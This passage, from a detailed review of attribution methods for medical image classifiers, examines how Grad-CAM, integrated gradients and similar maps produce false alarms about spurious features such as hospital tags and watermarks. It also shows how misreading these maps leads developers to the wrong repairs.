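The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best model uses x₃ to recover both signals and multiplies them, so its output is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂. The gradient of this output with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂. A gradient map would therefore mark the noise channel strongly in a patient whose signals are far apart, and not at all in one whose signals are equal. Someone who inspected only a few patients could conclude either that the model relies heavily on x₃ or that it ignores x₃, although it uses x₃ in the same way for every patient.

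Researchers rarely know for certain which pixels matter in a real brain scan, so in 2024 Oliveira and colleagues created a benchmark by inserting artificial lesions into slices from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The lesions loosely resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that often appear in real scans. Gjølbye and colleagues used a version with 7,500 images of 128 × 128 pixels, divided equally between training, tuning and testing. They evaluated a network's attribution maps only if it classified more than 90% of the test images correctly.

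In the two example slices, the patches that LIME scored above 0.9 matched the lesions less well than those from PatternLocal, the researchers' own method, which adjusts local scores using the training data. A radiologist who saw the LIME maps might have discarded the network, despite its accuracy, after concluding that it relied on healthy tissue. Two slices are too few to show how often this would happen, and a network could in principle be accurate while using something other than the lesion.

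The edge filters that had done so well on the moving Tetris shapes failed on these slices because the lesions had no clear edges. A method that works on simple artificial images may therefore fail to find a lesion in a brain scan. Even PatternLocal's patches did not match the lesions exactly, partly because each patch covers many pixels, and the method assumes that the same position in two images shows roughly the same part of the body. Gjølbye and colleagues advise treating all such maps as suggestive.

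## X-rays and CT scans: alarms raised by sound models

Researchers seldom know which brain imaging models are sound, so brain imaging gives little idea of how often sound models produce suspicious maps. With X-rays, researchers have trained networks that they could check directly for reliance on an irrelevant mark, then compared the maps of the sound and flawed ones.

False alarms have two sources. The attribution method may mark the wrong region, such as the heart when the model used the lungs. Or the map may be correct and the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from it, as a doctor might after seeing a high score for a suppressor. A better attribution method can fix only the first problem.

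### A hospital tag on the X-ray

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray and to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray. To produce flawed networks, they added an artefact to the training images of a single class. In one version, they put a hospital tag reading "MGH" on every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty group. In others, they added vertical stripes or blurred the background.

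They then computed a "spurious score" for each network. They took images that lacked the artefact and that the network had assigned to other classes, added the artefact, and measured the share that switched to the artefact's class. A score of 0.9 means that pasting the tag onto 100 such hand X-rays changes 90 of the predictions to "pre-puberty". They counted a network as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. The score does not depend on a map, so the researchers knew which networks were flawed before they computed any maps.

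They tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network. For each method, the False Alarm Measure compares the maps that a sound and a flawed network produce for the same image containing the artefact. If the two maps look alike, a reader who would reject the flawed network would probably reject the sound one too. A variant compares the sound network's map with an ideal map that marks only the artefact.

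The comparisons use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag:

| Images and method | Sound and flawed networks, image with tag (False Alarm Measure) | Sound and flawed networks, image without tag | Sound network and tag-only map | Flawed network and tag-only map |
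|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, gradients | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Hand, SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Hand, integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Hand, guided backpropagation | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Knee, gradients | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Knee, SmoothGrad | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Knee, integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Knee, guided backpropagation | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

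The sound networks' maps had a similarity of at least 0.41 to a map of the tag alone. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods mark the tag even when the network does not rely on it, and they report similar findings for the stripes.

Guided backpropagation was the best method for marking the tag in flawed networks, but it also had the highest False Alarm Measure. Earlier research had found that it partly reconstructs the input image regardless of what the network has learned. Because a tag has sharp edges and strong contrast, such a method will tend to mark it in any network.

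### How much of the similarity is anatomy

SSIM slides a small window over both images and compares their brightness, contrast and pattern at each position. For one window the formula is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values in the two images, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final figure is the average over all windows.

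Two maps of the same hand can score well on this measure for reasons unrelated to the tag. Both networks respond to the same bones, so their maps tend to have edges in the same places. Blank areas also count as agreement, because the formula gives exactly 1 when both windows are empty. If the tag affects 5% of the windows, even a blank map scores about 0.95 against the tag-only map.

The rule of thumb for reading the scores does not account for this. Adebayo and colleagues justify it by noting that two unrelated natural images score below 0.005, but maps of the same hand are related. Their results for images without the tag are a better baseline. For every method except guided backpropagation, the similarity score between the maps of sound and flawed networks without the tag was 66% to 78% of the score with it. For guided backpropagation on hands, adding the tag made the maps less similar.

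The results for the blurred background support the same conclusion. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the flawed networks' maps and a map of the background alone was only 0.13 to 0.21, so the networks' maps largely failed to mark the artefact. Yet the False Alarm Measure was 0.47 to 0.51, so the maps of the two networks must have resembled each other mainly in something other than the blur.

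Shared anatomy therefore probably accounts for much of the False Alarm Measure. The tag-only map contains no bones, so comparing against it avoids part of this problem, but blank areas can still affect the result. On hand X-rays, integrated gradients scored 0.46 for sound networks and 0.67 for flawed ones, a difference a careful reader might notice. On knee X-rays, the scores were 0.41 and 0.47. When the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of dogs, the gradient maps of sound networks were closer to the tag-only map (0.76) than those of flawed networks (0.71).

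Even a clean similarity score would not give the false alarm rate, which is the number of sound models out of 100 that the radiologist would reject. A network can also respond weakly to the tag without affecting its spurious score, because a tag can shift the output a little without changing the predicted class. Some of the marks on the sound networks' maps may therefore be correct.

Adebayo and colleagues got fewer false alarms from TCAV. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as a hospital tag, and TCAV measures how sensitive the score for a class is to that concept. It correctly indicated that the sound networks did not rely on the tag. But users can test only the concepts they think of, and TCAV did not reveal a flaw when the researchers left the artefact out of the concepts tested.

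### Training a classifier to judge the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticised these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* and proposed one closer to an error rate. They first tested the old measures on artificial maps for a simple task, telling hearts from ovals, in which a stripe was the artefact. Their ideal maps marked the stripe for a flawed network and the shape for a sound one. The two are easy to tell apart, so the False Alarm Measure should have been low, but it was 0.990, compared with 0.996 for maps made of random noise.

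Blank areas may explain the first figure but not the second. SSIM also approaches 1 when the values in both maps are small compared with the constants in the formula, so how a researcher scales the maps can affect the score more than what the maps mark. Adebayo and colleagues obtained values that vary much more, so their measure was not stuck at the top of its range in the same way.

The alternative is to train a second classifier to tell flawed networks from sound ones by their attribution maps. For each artefact, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on one map at a time from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

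| Artefact | Score for integrated gradients, flat shapes (dSprites) | Score for integrated gradients, 3D scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.99 |

These results are much more favourable to attribution maps. They also allow a rough estimate of how likely a flagged model is to be flawed. Suppose again that 20 of every 100 candidate models are flawed, and that the judge is equally accurate on sound and flawed ones. A judge that is 80% accurate flags 16 flawed models and 16 sound ones, so a flagged model has a 50% chance of being flawed. At 99% accuracy, the chance is about 96%.

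A radiologist could not expect to do as well as the judge. Although the paper's subtitle refers to "unknown spurious correlations", the judge had been given maps from 70 networks with the very artefact it had to detect. Some of its success also depended on patterns that people would miss. In the 3D scenes it was almost always right even about images that lacked the artefact and belonged to an unaffected class, yet Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that revealed the flaw. The maps therefore contain information about whether a network is sound, but a person looking for odd highlights may not be able to find it. The accuracies for simple shapes may also not carry over to X-rays.

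### How Grad-CAM can mark the wrong organ

Grad-CAM can mark an area of an image as the main reason for a prediction even when that area counted against it. Draelos and Carin (2020) describe this fault in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*.

The fault arises because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions. For example, a network that detects a lung disease might have a single feature map with two positions, one over the lung and one over the heart. The activation at each position is how strongly the feature is present there, and the gradient is how much the disease score rises per unit of activation there.

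| | Lung | Heart |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient | 4 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM: average gradient (1.5) × activation | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| HiResCAM: gradient at that position × activation | 4 | −3 |

If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, it equals 4 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 1, plus a constant. Setting the lung's activation to zero would lower the score by 4, and setting the heart's to zero would raise it by 3. So the lung is the only evidence for the disease, and the heart is evidence against it. But Grad-CAM gives the heart three times the value it gives the lung, and a radiologist who saw that map would think the network had relied on the wrong organ.

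Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position instead of by an averaged gradient, then adds up the results for all the feature maps. In the example, its values add up to the network's score, apart from the constant. Both methods normally hide negative values and rescale the rest, so the HiResCAM image would show a bright lung and a blank heart.

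The same fault can hide a shortcut. Suppose the position with activation 1 and gradient 4 is a metal token in the corner of the X-ray, and the other position is the lung. The network now relies on the token, but Grad-CAM marks the lung three times as strongly, so a reader would find nothing wrong with the map.

Whether the fault can occur depends on the network's final layers. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM, when applied at the last convolutional layer of certain networks, marks the positions that raise the score.

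| Final layers of the network | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each feature map, then one fully connected layer (ResNets, GoogLeNet, DenseNets) | Guarantee holds | Same map as HiResCAM |
| One fully connected layer, without averaging | Guarantee holds | Can mark the wrong place |
| One fully connected layer for each slice of a scan, then the average of the slice scores | Guarantee holds | Can mark the wrong place |
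| Several fully connected layers, or another design | No guarantee | No guarantee |

In the first row, the network averages each feature map, so the gradient is the same at every position and averaging the gradients changes nothing. Many popular medical networks work this way. A developer can therefore rule out this source of false alarms for some models by checking the design of the last layers.

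The guarantee applies to positions in the last feature maps, and in a deep network each position draws on a wide area of the original image. A mark over the lung shows that the features at that position raised the score, but those features may partly reflect tissue further away.

How a map looks is a poor guide to which method is right. Draelos and Carin showed online workers pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, for 250 combinations of photograph and object. For most types of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be better focused on the object. For dogs, they preferred Grad-CAM in 53% of comparisons and HiResCAM in 26%. But Grad-CAM tended to highlight more of the object than the network had used.

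### Results on chest CT scans

In medical images, the same tendency can make a map look worse. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (Draelos and Carin, 2021) used 36,316 chest scans labeled for 80 abnormalities. Its network, AxialNet, scores each slice of a scan separately and averages the results, so HiResCAM's guarantee holds, but Grad-CAM can mark the wrong place.

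Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on the same network and the same scans. For great vessel atherosclerosis, honeycombing and interstitial lung disease, both maps looked reasonable. For three lung findings (ground-glass changes, opacity and aspiration), Grad-CAM marked the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. They suspect that the network had learned a feature for "light grey" areas, which helps to find these abnormalities in dark lung tissue. The heart is light grey all over, and Grad-CAM discards information about where the feature mattered, so the heart dominates its map.

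In these examples the method clearly misrepresents the model, but they do not show how often this happens. The study also measured how much of the marked area lay in organs where the abnormality can occur. It did this for an ordinary AxialNet and for one trained with a mask loss, an extra penalty for using the wrong organs to raise an abnormality's score.

| Network | Share in the right organs, Grad-CAM | Share in the right organs, HiResCAM |
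|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| Training with the mask loss | 21.4% | 27.6% |

For the ordinary network, the two methods' maps were almost equally far from what a radiologist would expect. The averaging fault can ruin individual maps, but HiResCAM does not have it, so it cannot be the main reason about four-fifths of the marked area was in the wrong place. The fault mattered more in the second network. HiResCAM showed an improvement of a third, but a developer using Grad-CAM would have missed most of it and might have discarded the improved network, thinking the penalty had hardly worked.

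The low percentages do not prove that the networks were flawed. The researchers derived the permitted organs automatically from radiology reports and rough outlines of the lungs and central chest, and errors in these would lower the percentages. But a radiologist who rejected every network whose map strayed outside the right organ would have had reason to reject both networks.

### Maps and radiologists' outlines

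*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared attribution maps with radiologists' outlines of ten findings in chest X-rays. The study used seven attribution methods and three types of network. One group of radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group outlined the same findings to show how well human experts agree.

The researchers used two measures, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. The hit rate is the share of images in which the map's brightest point lies within the reference outline. They included only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding, so that wrong diagnoses would not lower the maps' scores.

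The best combination was Grad-CAM with a DenseNet. On average, it overlapped with the reference about a quarter less than the second group of radiologists did, and its hit rate was 29% lower. Lung lesions had the largest gap, with 76% less overlap. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, the maps scored 56% higher than the radiologists. The journal version of *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) also reports that the gap was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes.

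The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.97. But the brightest point of its map was on the device in only 36% of images, compared with over 90% for the radiologists. A reader could easily conclude from such maps that the network was using something other than the device.

The coarseness of the maps is a more likely explanation than the averaging fault, which is unlikely because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree for a standard DenseNet. According to Saporta and colleagues, Grad-CAM typically produces a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which software stretches over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell covers about 143 × 143 pixels. If a lesion measures 50 × 50 pixels and the map marks exactly the cell that contains it, the overlap is 12%. A thin tube can cross the right cell without passing through the cell's brightest point.

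The maps agreed more closely with the radiologists when the network was more confident, although the correlation across all ten findings was weak (0.29). A suspicious-looking map for an uncertain prediction is therefore especially weak evidence against the model as a whole.

These studies date from 2020 to 2022 and used convolutional networks, so the figures may not hold for newer designs. Grad-CAM is still in use, and the 2026 studies of liver tumours and enlarged hearts described earlier both relied on it.

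### When the map is correct

Saporta and colleagues list several possible causes of poor agreement between a map and an expert's outline. A flawed model may have a correct map, which is the case attribution methods were invented for. A good model may have an incorrect map, which they call the "nightmare scenario" because the clinic then rejects a working model. Both the model and the map may also be bad. They consider it difficult, if not impossible, to identify the cause from the agreement alone.

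Their list leaves out a good model with a correct map, because they define a good model as one that looks at the relevant region. But a sound model may use only part of a finding, or may also use other parts of the image. A network may need only the edges of the heart to recognise that it is enlarged, because enlargement is judged by width. A correct map would then mark two thin lines, which overlap little with an outline of the whole heart. A network that detects a tube may need only a short piece of it. A network may also use healthy tissue to judge the X-ray's overall brightness, which makes the tissue a suppressor.

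Draelos and Carin similarly argue that if a network recognises trains in photographs by their tracks, a correct map should mark the tracks, so overlap with an outline of the train cannot test whether the map is correct. A developer who picks the attribution method with the best overlap may be choosing the one that gives the least accurate picture of what the network does.

Even a correct map can be hard to interpret. In one case from the CT study, the patient was overweight and had atherosclerosis of the great vessels, and HiResCAM showed that the ordinary AxialNet had relied on fat in the body wall instead of the vessels. Excess weight is a known risk factor for atherosclerosis, so the association is real and would probably hold in other hospitals. A model that estimated a patient's risk could reasonably use it.

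AxialNet's task, however, was to detect atherosclerosis that is visible in the scan, and thin people can have it too. The network put the overweight patient's probability 170% above its average prediction, but put a thinner patient with obvious calcium deposits in the vessel only 108% above. After training with the mask loss, the thinner patient's figure rose to 157%. This comparison is better evidence of a flaw than the highlighted fat, because it concerns patients for whom the rule gives the wrong answer. But it involves only two people, and a clinic deciding whether to reject the original network would need to know how many cases it misses among thin patients.

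## Mistaking one data fault for another and correcting a sound model

An attribution map can correctly mark a feature without showing why the model uses it, and the right fix depends on the reason. If a watermark appears mostly on dog pictures, the developer should change the training data. If it appears equally often on dogs and cats, and the network only subtracts it from the picture, the developer should leave the network as it is. Clark and colleagues tested whether attribution maps can distinguish these cases.

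### Three training sets from the same photographs

The study of dog and cat pictures introduced earlier used three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. The class-tied version had the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the balanced version had it on half of each, and the third version had no watermarks. For each version, the researchers trained 25 networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three versions.

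| Training pictures | AUROC, class-tied test pictures | AUROC, balanced test pictures | AUROC, test pictures without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-tied | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The class-tied networks learned a shortcut, but the balanced networks are sound in all three conditions. The balanced networks may use the watermarked background as a suppressor, to remove the watermark from the animal, but they perform no worse on pictures without watermarks. An image network can probably detect whether there is a watermark to remove, whereas the two-feature classifier kept subtracting X₂ after the shared noise was gone.

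The networks that never saw a watermark in training are sound on clean pictures, but watermarks disturb them somewhat.

### Four reasons a map might mark the watermark

For every test picture, the researchers computed maps with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP), two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and deconvolution, an older method that passes positive signals backwards through the network. They divided the average importance of the pixels under the watermark by the average importance of all pixels, ignoring sign. A result of 2 means the watermarked pixels received twice the average importance.

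They considered four explanations for a high score, each of which predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Networks expected to have high watermark scores |
|---|---|
| Information: the watermark helps to predict the class | Mainly the class-tied networks |
| Suppression: the network removes the watermark from the animal | The class-tied and balanced networks |
| Novelty: the network has never seen a watermark | Only the networks trained without watermarks |
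| Salience: the watermark is visually prominent | All networks, whenever the watermark is visible |

They also allowed for a mixture of these causes, or none of them. Only the first pattern would make maps useful for finding shortcuts.

| Method | Watermark score, class-tied networks | Watermark score, balanced networks | Watermark score, networks trained without watermarks | Variation explained by whether the picture has a watermark | Variation explained by class-tied or balanced training |
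|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |

The first three columns are for pictures with a watermark. In pictures without one, the same area scored about 1.0 to 1.2. An edge filter, which uses no information from any network, scored the watermark at 1.7, the same as most methods did for the balanced networks. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience is the main cause of high scores.

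The pattern also partly fits novelty as an explanation. All five methods gave the watermark its highest score in the networks trained without one. A developer who rejected the networks whose maps highlighted the watermark most would therefore start with those that could not have learned to link watermarks with dogs. When the researchers included these networks in the comparison, the training data explained 8% to 31% of the variation, so the maps depend somewhat on the network.

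Those high scores may describe the network partly correctly. Watermarks reduce its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced pictures, so it clearly responds to them. But it would be a mistake to infer from the map that watermarks were associated with dogs in the training data.

The maps also showed only half of the shortcut. The watermark was always in the same place, so in the class-tied pictures its absence was as much evidence for "cat" as its presence was for "dog". Yet the maps gave the empty spot only slightly more than average importance, so a developer looking at a map of an unmarked cat would have seen nothing wrong.

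### How little the maps reveal about the fault

The 3% figure makes the maps look slightly worse than they are. Clark and colleagues calculated it over pictures with and without watermarks together. Most of the variation there comes from whether the watermark is visible, so other factors can explain little of it. But a developer worried about a watermark is looking at a picture that has one. Among watermarked pictures, whether training was class-tied or balanced explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation, according to the averages and standard errors in the paper.

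That is still not enough for a decision. Suppose a developer uses integrated gradients and flags any network that scores above the midpoint between the average scores of class-tied and balanced networks. If the scores are normally distributed, he would flag about 64% of the class-tied networks and 36% of the balanced ones. If 20 of 100 candidates were flawed, a flagged network would have about a 31% chance of being flawed, compared with 20% before he saw the map. He would probably do worse in practice, because this calculation uses scores averaged over five networks, and a single network's score would be noisier.

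The researchers also discarded the signs of the scores, which might have helped tell the two kinds of network apart. In a class-tied network, the watermark should push the output towards "dog" in nearly every picture, whereas in a balanced network the push should be small or inconsistent. Integrated gradients scores add up to the change in output, so their total would show this difference. But the developer could get the same total without a map, by running the network on the picture with and then without the watermark.

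### Inverted colours and lightness

The standard image encoding gives black a value of 0 and white a value of 1. Clark and colleagues reversed it and repeated the experiment. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed almost equally well, but some of the maps changed completely. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when a watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the class-tied and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when a watermark was present, which suggests that they respond more to sharp edges than to brightness.

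The baseline helps explain the reversal for integrated gradients, which scale each pixel's score by its difference from that baseline, here zero. A pale watermark has high values in the usual encoding, and so a large multiplier, but values near zero in the reversed encoding. How the software stores white can therefore affect whether a map looks suspicious. A developer could choose another baseline but would have to justify that choice too.

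The lightness study used a feature without edges. The researchers took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation channels. In the class-tied version, they darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the class-tied version had an AUROC of 0.97 on class-tied pictures but only 0.64 on balanced ones, a much larger drop than in the watermark study. Networks trained on the balanced version stayed at about 0.89 on both.

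This much more serious shortcut was hardly easier to see on the maps. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, no matter how the researchers had trained the network. If the maps had reflected what the networks had learned, brightening and darkening should have had similar effects, because they were equally common in training and equally informative.

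Deconvolution was the only method that responded to lightness as one would want from a method meant to find shortcuts. In the class-tied networks, it gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, and in the other networks it showed no noticeable difference. But it did no better than the other methods at distinguishing class-tied from balanced watermarks, so a developer could not know in advance when to trust it.

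### Limits of the watermark study

Clark and colleagues tested one kind of network, a fairly small convolutional one, and left the attribution methods at their default settings. They did not control the rest of the picture, so the cat or dog may sometimes have received as much importance as the watermark. They argue that a watermark with two to three times the average importance would still catch a reader's attention.

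Their results suggest that some apparent successes were easy cases, though they do not show that maps always follow salience. Brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a method that marked anything prominent would find them even if it revealed nothing about the network. The same doubt applies to the maps that marked the source tag on horse pictures, because the tag was conspicuous as well as informative. However, image edits also confirmed that finding, and this doubt does not affect them.

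The study is a preprint from Haufe's group. Haufe and colleagues cite it in another paper as evidence of a bias towards salient features, but the two papers share several authors, so the citation is not independent support.

### The wrong repair for each fault

A developer who misreads the map may apply a repair meant for a different fault.

| What is true of the data | What the reader concludes | Wrong repair | Likely result |
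|---|---|---|---|
| The watermark is equally common in both classes | The network has learned a shortcut | Dismiss the network, or retrain it on clean pictures | AUROC on balanced pictures falls from 0.89 to 0.87 |
| The training pictures have no watermarks, but new pictures do | Watermarks have contaminated the training data | Collect the training pictures again | The new network has the same weakness |
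| The disease itself causes the marked feature | The feature is a confounder | Delete the feature | The model loses real evidence of disease |
| A common cause links the feature and the disease everywhere | The association will vanish | Delete the feature | The model loses a reliable predictor |
| The watermark is tied to one class | The network only subtracts the watermark | Keep the network | AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when the link disappears |

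The loss in the first row is small because the researchers retrained on clean copies of the same pictures. A developer who cannot remove the watermarks would have to throw away half the pictures and would probably lose more.

In the second row, the training data lack the watermarks that will appear in use, but they have no fault to correct. Adding watermarks to some of the training pictures, equally often in each class, would help. The balanced networks, which were trained this way, have an AUROC of 0.89 on pictures with or without watermarks.

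The fourth row is easy to overlook because people often treat any confounder as a defect. Clark and colleagues give the example of a gene that causes both abnormalities in brain scans and the behavioural symptoms that lead to a diagnosis. The abnormalities do not cause the symptoms, but the gene links them biologically, and that link should hold in other hospitals. A model that predicts the diagnosis from scans would depend entirely on this link, so a developer who removed the abnormalities as "confounded" might leave the model nothing to predict from.

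The watermark is different because its link to dogs depends on a photographer who happens to prefer them. That link could break if he contributed fewer pictures, started to photograph cats or redesigned his logo. The map would look the same whether or not any of this was about to happen.

### Removing a protected attribute

The wrong repair is especially tempting when a model uses a protected attribute such as race or sex, because the law may prohibit the model from discriminating on it. The hiring model described earlier used sex to correct for managers' biased ratings. Clark and colleagues similarly argue that a model predicting whether a defendant will reoffend may be legally and ethically desirable if it includes race or sex only to remove that attribute's influence on the predictions.

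Suppose two groups reoffend equally often, but the police arrest members of group B more readily, so members of group B have two more arrests on record for the same behaviour. A model that counts arrests and subtracts 2 for members of group B would rate a person from group A with three arrests and a person from group B with five as equal risks. Its attribution map would highlight group membership. If an auditor deleted the group term, the model would overstate the risk of everyone in group B by two arrests.

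*Neural Additive Models* (2020) recommends this kind of deletion for a model trained on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model adds up one curve per feature, and its race curve suggested that the data might be racially biased. The researchers noted that a developer could correct this by setting the curve to zero. They expected the change to lower the AUROC but thought it might make the model fairer for bail decisions.

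They may well be right about Broward County, since nothing in their analysis shows that race was a suppressor there. But the curve alone does not prove them right, and neither does the lower AUROC, because deleting a suppressor would also lower it. An auditor would need to know whether the groups really reoffend at different rates and whether their arrest records mean the same thing. That is hard to find out if the records of reoffending have the same bias as the arrest records.

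*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by extending the activation pattern to models built from curves. The method uses the relationship between features in the data to avoid giving importance to suppressors. If the recorded outcomes are accurate, it could help an auditor recognise a group term that only makes a correction.

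### Training a network to have a better map

Some developers try to correct the map directly. They outline the region that should matter, called a mask, and penalise the network during training for relying on anything outside it. If suspicious maps were a good sign of poor generalisation, this should improve both the map and performance on new data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues set out to confirm this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2021), but found evidence against it.

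They compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

- **Masked training** shuffles the pixels outside the mask, so the network never sees what was there. At test time it sees the whole image.
- **ActDiff** penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the full and masked images.
- **Adversarial training** has a second network guess from those responses whether the image was masked, and trains the first to make this impossible.
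- **GradMask** penalises gradients outside the mask, using the difference between the two class scores.
- **Right for the Right Reasons (RRR)** also penalises gradients outside the mask, but uses the sum of the log probabilities of the classes.

For ActDiff, the quantity that training minimises is

classification error + λ · ‖o(masked image) − o(full image)‖

where o is the response of an internal layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

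The first test used artificial images with one or two crosses, and the network had to tell which. Each image also had a small box in one of the bottom corners. In training, the box's corner always indicated the number of crosses, but in testing this rule was reversed. The ordinary network relied entirely on the box and scored an AUROC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross test images the wrong way round.

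The network trained with masking solved the task, but its maps still marked the box. The network had never seen the box in training, so it could not have learned a rule about it. One plausible reason for the marking is that filters that detect the edges of a cross also respond to the edges of a box. A reader of these maps would have rejected the network for a shortcut it did not use. Across all the networks in this task, however, those with better maps tended to generalise better.

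### Chest X-rays with a reversed shortcut

That relationship disappeared with real X-rays. For the first task, recognising an enlarged heart, the researchers combined images from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the second task, detecting pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and its link to pneumonia was reversed between training and testing in the same way. The masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

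The table shows the overlap between the mask and the most important pixels on a gradient map, averaged over ten networks. The overlap measure is the same as in the chest X-ray benchmark.

| Training | Enlarged heart, AUROC | Enlarged heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
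| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Masked training gave the best predictions for enlarged hearts, although its maps were slightly worse than those of ordinary training. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best pneumonia maps but did no better than guessing, so a clinic that chose the network with the best maps would have chosen one that could not detect pneumonia. GradMask still improved on the ordinary network, which relied on the reversed shortcut and so did much worse than guessing.

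Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of an image. A mask cannot remove a confounder that lies within the region it marks, and the earlier pneumonia research found that the hospital can be identified from most regions of an X-ray, including the lungs. However, Viviano and colleagues used small datasets and extreme reversals, and they caution that maps and generalisation may be more strongly related in other settings.

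### Correcting data that had no fault

The same researchers repeated the experiment after removing the shortcuts from the training data. This more closely resembles the case of a developer who corrects a sound model because he dislikes its attribution map.

| Training | Enlarged heart, AUROC | Pneumonia, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Masked | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.63 | 0.60 |
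| Adversarial | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Masked training left the pneumonia network doing no better than guessing. GradMask did little harm, and on enlarged hearts it raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55. The network's predictions hardly improved, but a developer might mistake the higher overlap for proof of a successful repair.

The ActDiff figures may exaggerate the damage. When the researchers allowed much weaker penalties, the score for enlarged hearts returned to 0.93. The pneumonia score stayed at 0.61 even with a penalty weight (λ) of about 10⁻¹⁵, which should have almost no effect on training. The search had also chosen a learning rate 55 times lower than for ordinary training, so poor tuning may explain part of the drop in performance.

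Tuning is another practical problem. In the main experiment, Viviano and colleagues chose λ using validation data in which the shortcut was already reversed. When they used validation data with the same shortcut as the training data and set λ to 1, the pneumonia networks trained with ActDiff scored 0.83 in validation and 0.33 in testing. GradMask scored 0.92 and 0.37, the same as ordinary training. They therefore recommend validation data from a different environment. But a developer who has such data can measure the fault directly and has less need to look for it on an attribution map.

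### Later tests of this kind of training

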